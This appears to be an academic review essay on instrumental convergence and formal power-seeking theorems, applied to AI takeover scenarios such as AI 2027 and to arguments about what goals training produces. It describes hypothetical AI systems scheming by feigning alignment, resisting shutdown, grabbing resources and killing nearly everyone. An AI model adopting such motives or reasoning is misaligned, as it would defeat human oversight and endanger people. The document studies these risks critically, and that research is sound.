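In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be making a mistake if it stopped to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

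Some defenders have told Gallow that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent system than for humans. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so to call the drawbacks small is to assume something about the system's desires. This is a good answer where the drawback is lost time or a dislike of the means, but the chance of failure also depends on ability. If the mathematical system became clever enough to seize the world's computers 95% of the time, it would solve 855 problems on average by trying, well above the 600 it would solve with the computers it already had. But a cleverer system would probably also solve more problems with those computers. If it could solve 860, it would again do better not to try. Defenders therefore have to show that greater ability improves a system's odds of taking over faster than it reduces what the system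 would gain.

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether usefulness even establishes the middle thesis. Nearly all philosophers agree that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. The natural reading is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but this doesn't specify what to compare the act with. Comparing it with doing nothing fails in simple cases. For example, a university might hire a job applicant only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing is then his only way to get the job, yet it cannot make the job more likely than doing nothing would.

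Sharadin favours an account on which an act promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. On this account, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete without a stated alternative. Seizing the world's computers would serve the mathematical system better than sitting idle, but worse than working on its problems. Sharadin concludes that neither this account nor a rival one, based on how well an act fits a goal, supports Bostrom's worrying conclusion.

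He is right that the general statement is incomplete. But a defender can complete it by naming the agent's best alternative, and the argument is then about tradeoffs and odds in a particular situation, as it was for Gallow. In a footnote, Sharadin suggests that reasons of this kind, if they exist, are usually extremely weak, which is a bigger problem for forecasters. A system could have some reason to want a distant galaxy and still not give up anything it cared about to get one.

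### Agents with random desires

If a forecaster knows nothing about an agent's goals, one way to test the thesis is to pick the goals at random and see what the agent tends to do. Gallow tries this with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He assumes that every outcome for the world is equally likely to please her, and that how much she likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much she likes another. If Sia then makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize the Earth and the other is to go on calculating pi.

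Gallow does find some tendencies in longer sequences of choices. Suppose that Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, can see a list of ten prizes, one for each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first day's prize only if she likes it best of the ten, so there is a 90% chance that she waits. She is therefore more likely to keep her options open. But this tendency can work against survival. It favours a round of Russian roulette over a safe choice if the safe choice ends the game and surviving the round leads to another choice. Gallow also finds a tendency towards acts with more certain results, but this does not obviously favour gathering resources.

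The other tendency he finds is for agents to preserve their own desires, which supports one of the five goals on Bostrom's list. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not thereby irrational, since it no longer has the goal it is failing to serve. Still, an agent that sees the change coming may want to prevent it. For example, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to give its successor different goals, and it acts while it still has its own goals.

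Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney thinks the thesis contains an important truth, and he wants a more general result than the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, which assume a particular kind of goal. He defines having more power as being able to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If that option widens what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would run at least a small risk to get it.

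Survival comes close to this description, because a living agent can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had died. Money, energy and computing power also come fairly close, since they help with many different projects. Tarsney admits, though, that treating them as useful for any end at all is quite an idealisation.

Tarsney and Gallow get different results largely because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, several routes can lead to the same outcome, so an agent that gains resources can still reach every outcome it could before, plus some new ones. Gallow counts the route as part of the outcome. A world in which Sia steals a paperclip is different from one in which she buys it, and she may care about the difference. In his model, no option can lead to all the outcomes another does and more, because choosing a different option changes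 the outcome.

This matters for the claim that no principle stops the agent, because a principle is a preference about how to reach a goal. Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power. He replies that someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect such a dislike than a liking for power, so a tendency to seek power may well survive. That is fair for agents with random goals, but developers do not choose goals at random, and they are trying to train honesty and restraint into their systems. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and he accepts that their values could make them disinclined to seek power.

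### When near-absolute power is within reach

Real choices usually involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what an agent with random goals will tend to choose. In an example adapted from his proof, there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the rest.

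| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | Rule one out |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | Favour one |

The first agent wants protection against the one thing it dislikes, while the second wants the best chance of getting the one thing it likes. A forecaster who knows nothing about their goals cannot rank the options by power in a way that predicts both choices.

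This problem largely disappears if an option offers near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want that. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power. Even then, a system may not try if its prospects are already very good or if trying would mean giving up a great deal. In a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and no one can hope to dominate, the thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting what a system will do.

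He also warns that seeking power does not have to mean taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping the others suggested, each has absolute power over the topping. One person's power comes at others' expense when people want different things and will not defer to each other. That is plausible for a misaligned AI system and its developer, but it is an extra assumption about both.

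Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry about catastrophe. Writing a scenario forecast is harder than justifying that worry, because the forecaster has to specify how much the system wants and what it would give up to get it.

### Which thesis the scenarios need

The weak thesis does not support any of the scenarios that end with AI systems taking or dividing outer space, because an AI system could identify a galaxy as useful and never try to get one.

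The bargain in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends only on the middle thesis, extended to distant space. DeepCent-2 cares so little about China that even a weak reason to want more of space would justify the bargain.

The race ending depends on the strong thesis, since Consensus-1 takes the Earth as well as space and kills nearly everyone. Tarsney's result supports the scenario most at this point, because by 2030 nobody can resist the AI systems, which removes most of the drawbacks and risks that might have held them back. But the result doesn't explain why the systems are indifferent to people or lack a principle against killing. The AI Futures Project has to explain both through its account of Agent-4's training.

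Veld's scenario is harder to explain with this argument, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 gamble on a takeover with only a 10% chance of success. They are far from having absolute power, and at those odds most goals would favour carrying on peacefully if they could. The prospect of being outcompeted by the United States makes the gamble more attractive, as the prospect of being switched off after 90 problems would for the mathematical system. But instrumental convergence does not explain why they value each additional galaxy almost as much as the last.

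## What the formal results on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom made verbal arguments for instrumental convergence. Since then, several researchers have proved theorems about when an agent would gather resources or keep its options open. A proof requires explicit assumptions about cost, distance and other agents, which a verbal argument can leave vague, so a reader can check whether a scenario forecast meets those assumptions.

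### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) comes closest to modelling an agent that gathers resources across space. Its model universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy. For example, the agent might be unable to affect a distant region until it has acquired and used the resources that space travel requires.

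When the agent stops acting, it values the universe at

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i* and Uᵢ(*s*ᵢ) is the value the agent places on it. The agent follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same value for it. It then has no reason to act there except to get resources for use elsewhere.

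Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent invests and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually pay back the energy it took to make them. The two researchers prove three theorems:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
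2. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The same is true of a region the agent cares about, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Suppose that a system can solve 600 mathematical problems with its own computers, and 620 if it also collects energy from a moon of Jupiter. If collecting the energy yields more than it uses and the system is indifferent to the moon, every best plan involves collecting some. The system would still take the energy if it valued an untouched moon as much as 10 solved problems, but it would leave the moon alone if it valued an untouched moon as much as 30.

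The proofs are short, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, described the model as "not intended to be surprising". The theorems are also weaker than they may sound, because they show only that the agent takes something from the region. It would take everything only if each further unit of resources were useful too.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example, the Bit Universe, in which each further unit is useful. Every region is a row of cells, each containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it cares about one region with four 0s and has nothing else to burn, it can get at most two 1s, because it has to burn two cells for the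 energy to change the other two. If there is a second region of four cells that it doesn't care about, it can burn all of those and get four 1s.

An agent that cares about the second region also changes it, burning nearly every cell there or setting it to 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask readers to imagine that people live in this region. Since human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, people would probably dislike the result in either case.

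In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the case of indifference plausible but unoriginal. His example is that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. For an agent that does care, he argues that designers would choose how much weight it gives to the human region. They would presumably make that weight large, and the agent would then bring resources into the region. This is a good reply to the fear that the agent would drain the region, but a large weight only makes the agent care more about the number of 1s, without making it want what the residents want.

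Thorstad also objects that the third theorem describes an ordinary tradeoff between one region and another. Philosophers have proposed many ways for an agent to resist harmful tradeoffs, including firm limits on what it may do to anyone, aversion to risk, and capped utility. Developers might find these hard to train into a real system, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that difficulty.

### Distance, cost and opposition

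The four claims behind the forecasts enter this model in different ways. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent pursues long-run outcomes. It cares only about how things end, so it loses nothing by waiting. Resources that take a million years to arrive are as good as resources at hand, provided the agent can use them before it stops. The model also cannot represent most principles, because an outcome's value depends only on the final states of the regions, not on how the agent produced them. For example, the agent cannot object to breaking a promise unless it dislikes the state that results.

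The second theorem applies only if more resources would be useful to the agent, so it doesn't cover an agent that can already get everything it wants without them.

Some writers have suggested that a powerful AI system would ignore the Earth because there is far more energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that it could take both. To show that it would leave the Earth alone, one would have to establish that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They doubt this, because an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or roughly three kilowatt-hours, and the living matter on it holds about ten times that much energy.

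This reply is strong if nobody can fight back. The model has no opponents that make their own plans. It can include people or rival systems only if the agent has a general way to predict how they will respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade and cooperate as long as that gained it more than force would. If rivals could destroy what the agent had invested, seizing their territory would no longer be a "cheap lunch".

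The theorems therefore fit the race ending of *AI 2027*, where nobody can resist Consensus-1, much better than they fit Veld's scenario, where Agent-4 and Deep-2 face a stronger opponent. Even in the race ending, the theorems assume the AI's indifference to people rather than prove it.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what an agent would tend to do if we knew its environment but not its goal. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It consists of:

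- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state.

A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A patient agent has a *γ* close to 1.

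Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[V\*(*s*, *γ*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the total reward that an optimal policy would earn starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't affect it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. Without this factor, the total would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

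For example, suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward there. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, its starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. A state has more power if an agent starting there could do well under more of its possible goals.

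The definition of power assumes that the agent can find its best policy. Turner and his co-authors note that some policy would lead their reader to choose the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore suggest a second measure, based on the best policy the agent knows, which rises as the agent learns.

### What "most" counts

Suppose a very patient agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, where it would stay forever. The right branch leads to a junction from which it can choose any of three end states. If the rewards for the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. The best end state is therefore on the right with probability 3/4.

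Turner and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion without assuming random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 goes to the left branch in 6 of these and to the right branch in 18. Swapping the left reward with one on the right turns any assignment that favours the left into one that favours the right, so assignments favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right.

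In the theorems, "most" means that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour going right as favour going left. An agent "tends" to go right if going right is optimal under most reward functions in this sense, so "tends" doesn't describe an inclination inside any particular agent.

If the end state on the left is shutdown, optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and his co-authors apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*, keeping its rules of movement but replacing its score with other reward functions. In one position, going left gets the player killed, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

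The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If *γ* is 0, the agent cares only about its next reward. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, it is then equally likely to prefer either branch, however many end states lie beyond. The most widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so it assumes that they pursue long-run outcomes and value late rewards as much as early ones. Another theorem covers every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires.

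Optimal agents do not always seek power, either. In one environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and a second action to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is still twice as likely to be optimal, because the state with more power is a detour for most goals. Gallow's milk-fetching system would have the same reason not to stop and hoard resources.

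### Why the count may mislead

Thorstad doubts that counting rearranged goals reveals much about what a real agent will do. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four outcomes, 18 would lead him to commit a crime. But he acts on the values he has, and the number of possible crimes does not make it likely that he could have ended up with values that favour committing one.

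Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, there are three end states elsewhere, and rewards are random, the best state has a 9/12 chance of being in Dreamland, which is again 3/4. If we trust this way of counting states, developers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

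The same problem would arise if a forecaster used the theorem to predict that AI systems will be interested in distant space. The forecaster could describe one future in which a system stays on Earth and a million in which it rearranges the galaxies, and conclude that nearly every goal favours rearranging the galaxies. Another forecaster could divide the future on Earth into a million versions and get a very different count. The count is informative only if the agent's goals distinguish between the futures on the list. A system that wanted to finish a set of accounts would be indifferent between almost all of those futures.

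Turner and his co-authors do not claim that all rearrangements are equally likely in practice. They write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. They add that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they may find it hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects in a 2024 paper that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. The theorem is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but it matters less as they learn more about how developers trained the agent.

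### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies, and they cannot observe their whole environment. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives these as reasons for seeking a more general result. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimal agent with any retargetable decision procedure, meaning one that can be redirected from one kind of outcome to another by changing its settings. The settings might be a reward function, but they can be much simpler.

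Turner and Tadepalli show that if one set of outcomes is larger than another and a procedure is retargetable in the right way, most of its settings lead to the larger set. In one of their examples, a procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Replacing 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, so the procedure is retargetable, and five of its six settings lead to B. They apply the result to what systems would learn to do in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

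The number example involves no goals, foresight or wish for power, which shows that the result is general but also that "tend to seek power" can mean very little in it. The tendency is a fact about the range of possible settings, and developers choose which setting to use. The theorem also doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses A whatever its settings. An AI system that accepted shutdown under every reward function its developers might plausibly use would resemble that procedure. If developers could train such a principle into a system, the theorem would give no reason to expect the system to resist them.

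Turner and Tadepalli connect the theorem to advanced AI with an argument they call speculative. They suggest that different reward functions would give a trained agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most reward functions would produce agents that seek power.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) include training in the model. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, and define the training-compatible goal set as the goals that fit the rewards it received. Training covers only some situations, so many goals fit. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or avoid it. They prove that one can change a goal to favour avoiding shutdown without changing any reward in the training data. If the agent is equally likely to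 have learned any goal in the set, it will probably avoid shutdown.

Their argument makes the fork relevant to a trained agent. If training never included any of the four end states, it does not determine their rewards, and the three on the right still outnumber the one on the left. If training had included shutdown and rewarded it highly, different goals would fit the training.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override that reviews the theorems, observes that Krakovna and Kramár replace the idealisation of optimal behaviour with another, that the agent learns some goal compatible with its training. The assumption that every such goal is equally likely is especially doubtful. A system that had accepted its overseers' decisions in thousands of varied cases might well accept a new kind of shutdown order, even though countless other goals would fit the same training. It might also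 have learned to accept decisions only when resisting would fail. The theorem cannot show which is more likely, because that depends on how training shapes what a system does in new cases.

Turner later argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. If he is right, a system trained with a reward function may not follow the optimal policy for it, so his earlier theorem is less informative about trained systems than its title might suggest.

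### From keeping options open to taking everything

The four results use "power" and "most" in different ways, and none of them proves that AI systems will disempower humanity.

| Result | What counts as seeking power | What "most" or "tend" ranges over | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Taking resources from a region | Nothing: it covers every best plan | The resources are cheap and useful, and nobody fights back |
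| Turner and colleagues | Moving to states from which the agent could achieve more goals | Rearrangements of a reward function | The agent is optimal and, for the widest result, completely patient |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Reaching a larger set of outcomes | Settings of a decision procedure | Changing the settings can redirect the choice |
| Krakovna and Kramár | Avoiding shutdown in a new situation | Goals that fit the training | The agent learns a goal, and all that fit are equally likely |

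Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. An agent could seek power in Turner's sense to benefit humanity or save the whales. It could even shut itself down if it valued that most. Thorstad thinks the theorems mainly support the claim that an agent that already had a catastrophic goal would resist being switched off, which gives no reason to expect an agent to have such a goal.

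Turner and his co-authors rely on a conjecture to get from keeping options open to gathering resources. They expect very patient optimal agents to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power would disempower other agents. In 2022, Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI released POWERplay, a set of tools for measuring incentives to seek power in small simulated worlds, including worlds with several agents. Tarsney's later theorems give firmer predictions mainly where an agent could gain near-absolute power.

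The definition of power fits Agent-4 in *AI 2027* unusually well. Agent-4 doesn't know what it will eventually want, so it has reason to choose whatever would serve it best on average across the goals it might adopt. POWER measures roughly this, if the average weights each goal by the probability Agent-4 gives it. More resources would usually help, but so would avoiding irreversible losses. Turner and his co-authors suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. Killing almost everyone also removes options, including every future in which Agent-4 decides that it cares about people. While humans could still shut Agent-4 down, leaving them alive might have removed more of its options than it preserved. By 2030 they no longer can, so a wish to keep its options open would give it a reason to spare them.

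## Forecasting the goals that training will produce

Krakovna and Kramár assumed that an AI system was equally likely to have learned any goal that fitted its training. A forecaster needs to know which of those goals are more likely. Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* tries to work this out for Agent-3, the system that comes just before Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. It sorts Agent-3's possible goals into six groups and gives arguments for and against each.

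Agent-3's goals depend on how the company trains it. Its training material includes video games, mathematics and coding problems, computer tasks, and records of earlier models doing AI research. Software checks some of the answers, and other AI systems grade the rest. The company devotes about 95% of its research effort and its computing power for experiments to making the system better at such tasks. The Spec matters for only a small portion of them, mostly ones that resemble conversations with a chatbot or involve harmful requests.

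### Six groups of goals

The most straightforward possibility is that Agent-3 follows the Spec, since the company is training it to. But the graders make mistakes. If Agent-3 sometimes scores better by appearing honest than by being honest, training will push it away from the Spec in those cases.

Agent-3 might instead adopt its developers' intentions, even where they conflict with the Spec. Like a legal code, a long Spec will have gaps and unintended consequences, and a system this capable could tell what its writers meant. However, it could understand their intentions without sharing them. The company's hundreds of employees also don't all intend the same thing, and their intentions affect training less directly than the Spec, which the graders consult.

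A third group covers distorted versions of the Spec or of the developers' intentions. Some parts of a Spec are easier to train than others. Learning never to threaten users doesn't hurt a system's performance, but it finishes fewer tasks if it keeps checking whether its work serves an unethical scheme. Suppose the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 starts to consider whether humanity would be better off if AI research slowed down. This takes time away from the research, so training favours the convenient belief that the company's plans are good for everyone. The main argument against this group is that a misaligned system might not think about its goals in terms of the Spec at all.

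Agent-3 could also become a reward-seeker, an AI that aims for a high score in training. Any other aim will sometimes lower its score, and training will then make it care more about the score. But such conflicts may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training. People also learn from rewards in the brain, and few make those rewards their main goal, although heroin addicts come close. The company could also test for reward-seeking by offering a high score for something that plainly violates the Spec.

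Proxy goals, which merely correlated with high reward in training, are the group that matters most for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's example is a small neural network trained to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Similarly, an AI system trained on thousands of video games might acquire the goal of raising scores, and a score counter added to its office software would then distract it from its work.

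Instrumentally convergent goals, such as gathering resources, are a special case of proxy goals. A system might also become curious or averse to repetition. Kokotajlo gives two arguments against expecting Agent-3 to learn convergent goals. First, the Spec and the developers' intentions are also good guides to high reward, so Agent-3 might learn those instead. Second, convergent goals are a rather specific choice among all the proxies it could learn.

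The final group contains all other goals. Agent-3 might take its goals from science fiction, reach them through its own moral reasoning, or discover an objective morality, if there is one. Most possible goals belong in this group, but it is hard to explain why training would produce any particular one.

Only the group of proxies and convergent goals includes a desire for resources for their own sake. A system with other goals might still gather resources as a means, and the amount it wanted would depend on the goal. A reward-seeker might want enough computing power to get a perfect score, while a system that followed a Spec about humanity's long-term interests might decide to settle other planets.

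Agent-3 could also have several kinds of goal at once. In a weighted mixture, it trades them off all the time, like a person who gives 10% of her income to charity and spends the rest on her family. In an if-else mixture, it pursues different goals in different situations. For example, it might pursue high scores 95% of the time but obey the Spec whenever the Spec clearly forbids something, even if obeying lowers its score.

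A commenter on *What goals will AIs have?* (2025), the forum version of the forecast, thought the six groups left out the most important question, whether the AI will mainly care about results. The commenter suggested that a slightly wrong goal about results could lead to catastrophe through instrumental convergence, while an AI that had learned a slightly wrong version of honesty would work badly but not necessarily cause a disaster. Kokotajlo agreed that the question was important, but thought it would be easier to answer after ruling out some of the six groups. If Agent-3 follows the Spec, one can read the Spec to see whether it lets the system break principles for the greater good. If Agent-3 seeks reward, he wrote, it will be "a nasty consequentialist, albeit hopefully a rather myopic one".

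### What the credences measure

These are the full credences that Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave for the goals that would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour:

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Spec says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| High reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
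| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| An if-else mixture | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted mixture | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Kokotajlo's credences for the first six rows add up to 260%, and those of the other two forecasters add up to 250% each, because the groups can overlap. Each forecaster therefore expected, on average, about two and a half of the six groups to feature prominently.

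The table puts proxies and convergent goals in the same row, so it gives no separate probability for the convergent goals that *AI 2027* uses. Larsen's 80% could mostly reflect harmless proxies, such as a liking for score counters. The reader who asked about results also found it unnatural to group the two. A goal can feature prominently in a system without controlling what the system does when its goals conflict. The table is also about Agent-3, while the convergent goals that drive the plot are Agent-4's.

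Lifland discussed the story's choice in August 2026 on *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. He said the team had tried to choose the most likely option on big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and had then filled in details that were individually unlikely. One of these was that the AI would adopt convergent goals as terminal ones. He thought the team had given this a probability of "maybe 10% or 20% or something", but said he had forgotten the exact number.

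This is compatible with his 50% for the whole row, since a narrower claim should have a lower probability. It also means the story depicts a possibility that even its authors consider less likely than not. The race ending's full description of Agent-4 would have to be less likely still, because it also includes ambitions that extend to other galaxies and almost no concern for people.

The team had much less to work with when forecasting goals than when forecasting the speed of AI progress. To model takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing humans, the team estimated how long human researchers alone would need to reach each milestone, then divided by how much AI would speed up their work. If humans needed three years for a step and AI made them five times faster, the step would take about seven months. Anyone who disputes either number can substitute another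 and see how the date changes.

The team had no such model for alignment. Lifland recalled that they stood at a whiteboard and tried to decide what goals the AI had at each point in the story, and why. They made it misaligned probably because most of them already expected that. Lifland has since worked on a very simple model in which the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, compared with what it would devote to capabilities at full speed, and on how good its leaders' decisions are. He thinks the model still lacks the hard part, which is a way to work out what goals a given training process could produce and how far each safety measure would narrow them down.

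### How a means could become an end

Kokotajlo does offer a mechanism for the story's choice of goals. In its central step, which is also what changes Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, training removes the reasoning that leads from being a good assistant to gathering resources, because that reasoning takes computation. The habit of gathering resources remains. According to the goals forecast, the model first learns to predict internet text in pretraining, which teaches it to play almost any role. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and it takes on the role of an assistant. It forms habits later, on tasks that require it to work alone for half an hour or more. Its goals change less and less as training continues, so a habit tends to remain after the reasoning behind it is gone.

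Omohundro and Bostrom's argument helps explain why gathering resources would earn rewards on such tasks. The mechanism depends most heavily on a claim about how neural networks learn, which is that training will remove the reasoning behind this behavior. Suppose that checking whether a task really needs more processors lowers a system's score by 1 point per task, and that taking processors it doesn't need lowers it by 50. Dropping the check then raises the system's average score only if extra processors would be a mistake in fewer than one task in fifty. A company that charged its AI for computing time could make them a mistake much more often. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has a drive to budget its computing power as well as a drive to get more of it.

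Training could resolve a conflict between a system's goals and its rewards in other ways. Kokotajlo compares the system to an employee who joins an organisation because he believes in its mission, but whose colleagues reward him for other things. He might stop believing in the mission, redefine it to fit what he is already doing, stop thinking about the big picture, or persuade himself that his job serves the mission better than it does. An AI system that did the last of these would believe that more processors always helped its users. It would still want processors as a means of helping users, and evidence that they didn't help could change its mind.

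Even if the reasoning disappears, the remaining drive may be modest. Bostrom's digit-calculating machine would try to use every star because more energy always serves its final goal. When a means becomes an end, how far the system pursues it depends on what the system learned in training, rather than on another goal. Kokotajlo allows that this change may happen only in a limited set of circumstances that grows over time. A system might collect processors whenever it runs experiments but not when it writes letters.

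The drive would have to meet several further conditions to become unlimited. It would have to cover matter and energy in general, not just the processors and budgets the system handled in training. It would also need to have no ceiling. As long as neither reaches ten times its usual budget, a system that would stop seeking more at that point behaves just like one that would never stop, so training gives no reason to favour the second. The drive would have to outlast the task at hand, although most of Agent-3's training tasks take far less than a week. It would have to give weight to resources that take thousands of years to reach, which no training task is likely to involve. It would also have to outweigh the system's other drives and any principles the system had kept from its role as an assistant.

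*AI 2027* relies on reflection to fill some of these gaps. Lifland said the team imagined an AI with many competing drives that became capable enough to think philosophically about how to reconcile them, and so adopted convergent goals as its top goal. This is possible, but reflection can also weaken a drive. A woman who realises that she hoards food because she grew up poor may decide that she no longer needs to. An AI that traced its drive to acquire processors to a quirk of its training might likewise decide to ignore it.

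### Counting goals and selecting motives

Other researchers start from the goals that would survive training, however those goals arose. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the theoretical arguments for and against expecting AIs to scheme. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that training will not change it, while waiting for a chance to gain power.

The counting argument for scheming starts from the fact that very different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. A system that wants to cover the galaxy with solar panels and one that wants to fill it with poetry would both do well in training to avoid being changed. Only a few goals amount to wanting what the developers want, while a huge number would give a system a reason to pretend that it does. If training picks more or less at random among the systems that score well, it will probably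 pick one of these schemers.

A related argument holds that training tends to find simple goals because they are easier to learn. This would favor a schemer over an honest assistant, which needs an accurate idea of honesty and of helpfulness. Almost any long-term goal would motivate a schemer to perform well in training, so it can have whichever one is simplest. Kokotajlo mentions this possibility briefly in his category of other goals.

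If these arguments are right, resource-seeking will be common among advanced AI systems but will usually be a means to other goals. It will also be hard to see in training, because a schemer has reason to hide it. But the arguments assume much of what a forecaster of space settlement wants to know. A system has a reason to protect its goals through months of training only if those goals concern what happens afterwards. Counting long-term goals therefore can't show that a system will have one. The count also depends on how one divides the possible goals, which is the problem Thorstad raised with his network of sheep-counting states.

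In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed another approach, the behavioural selection model. It predicts an AI's motives by identifying which ones would lead to the behaviour that training selects. According to a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, motives that lead to nearly identical behaviour in training can have radically different results once the AI is in use.

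Suppose a system learns to request more processors whenever it has a hard problem. It might do so because the processors help its user, because they raise its score, because it likes having them, or because its developers expect it to and it is waiting for a chance to pursue another goal. Training would preserve each of these motives equally well. The approach is useful because it makes a forecaster list all of them, and explain why training would produce one rather than the others, before choosing one for a scenario. On its own, it gives no more reason to expect a system that wants processors for their own sake than a system with one of the other motives.

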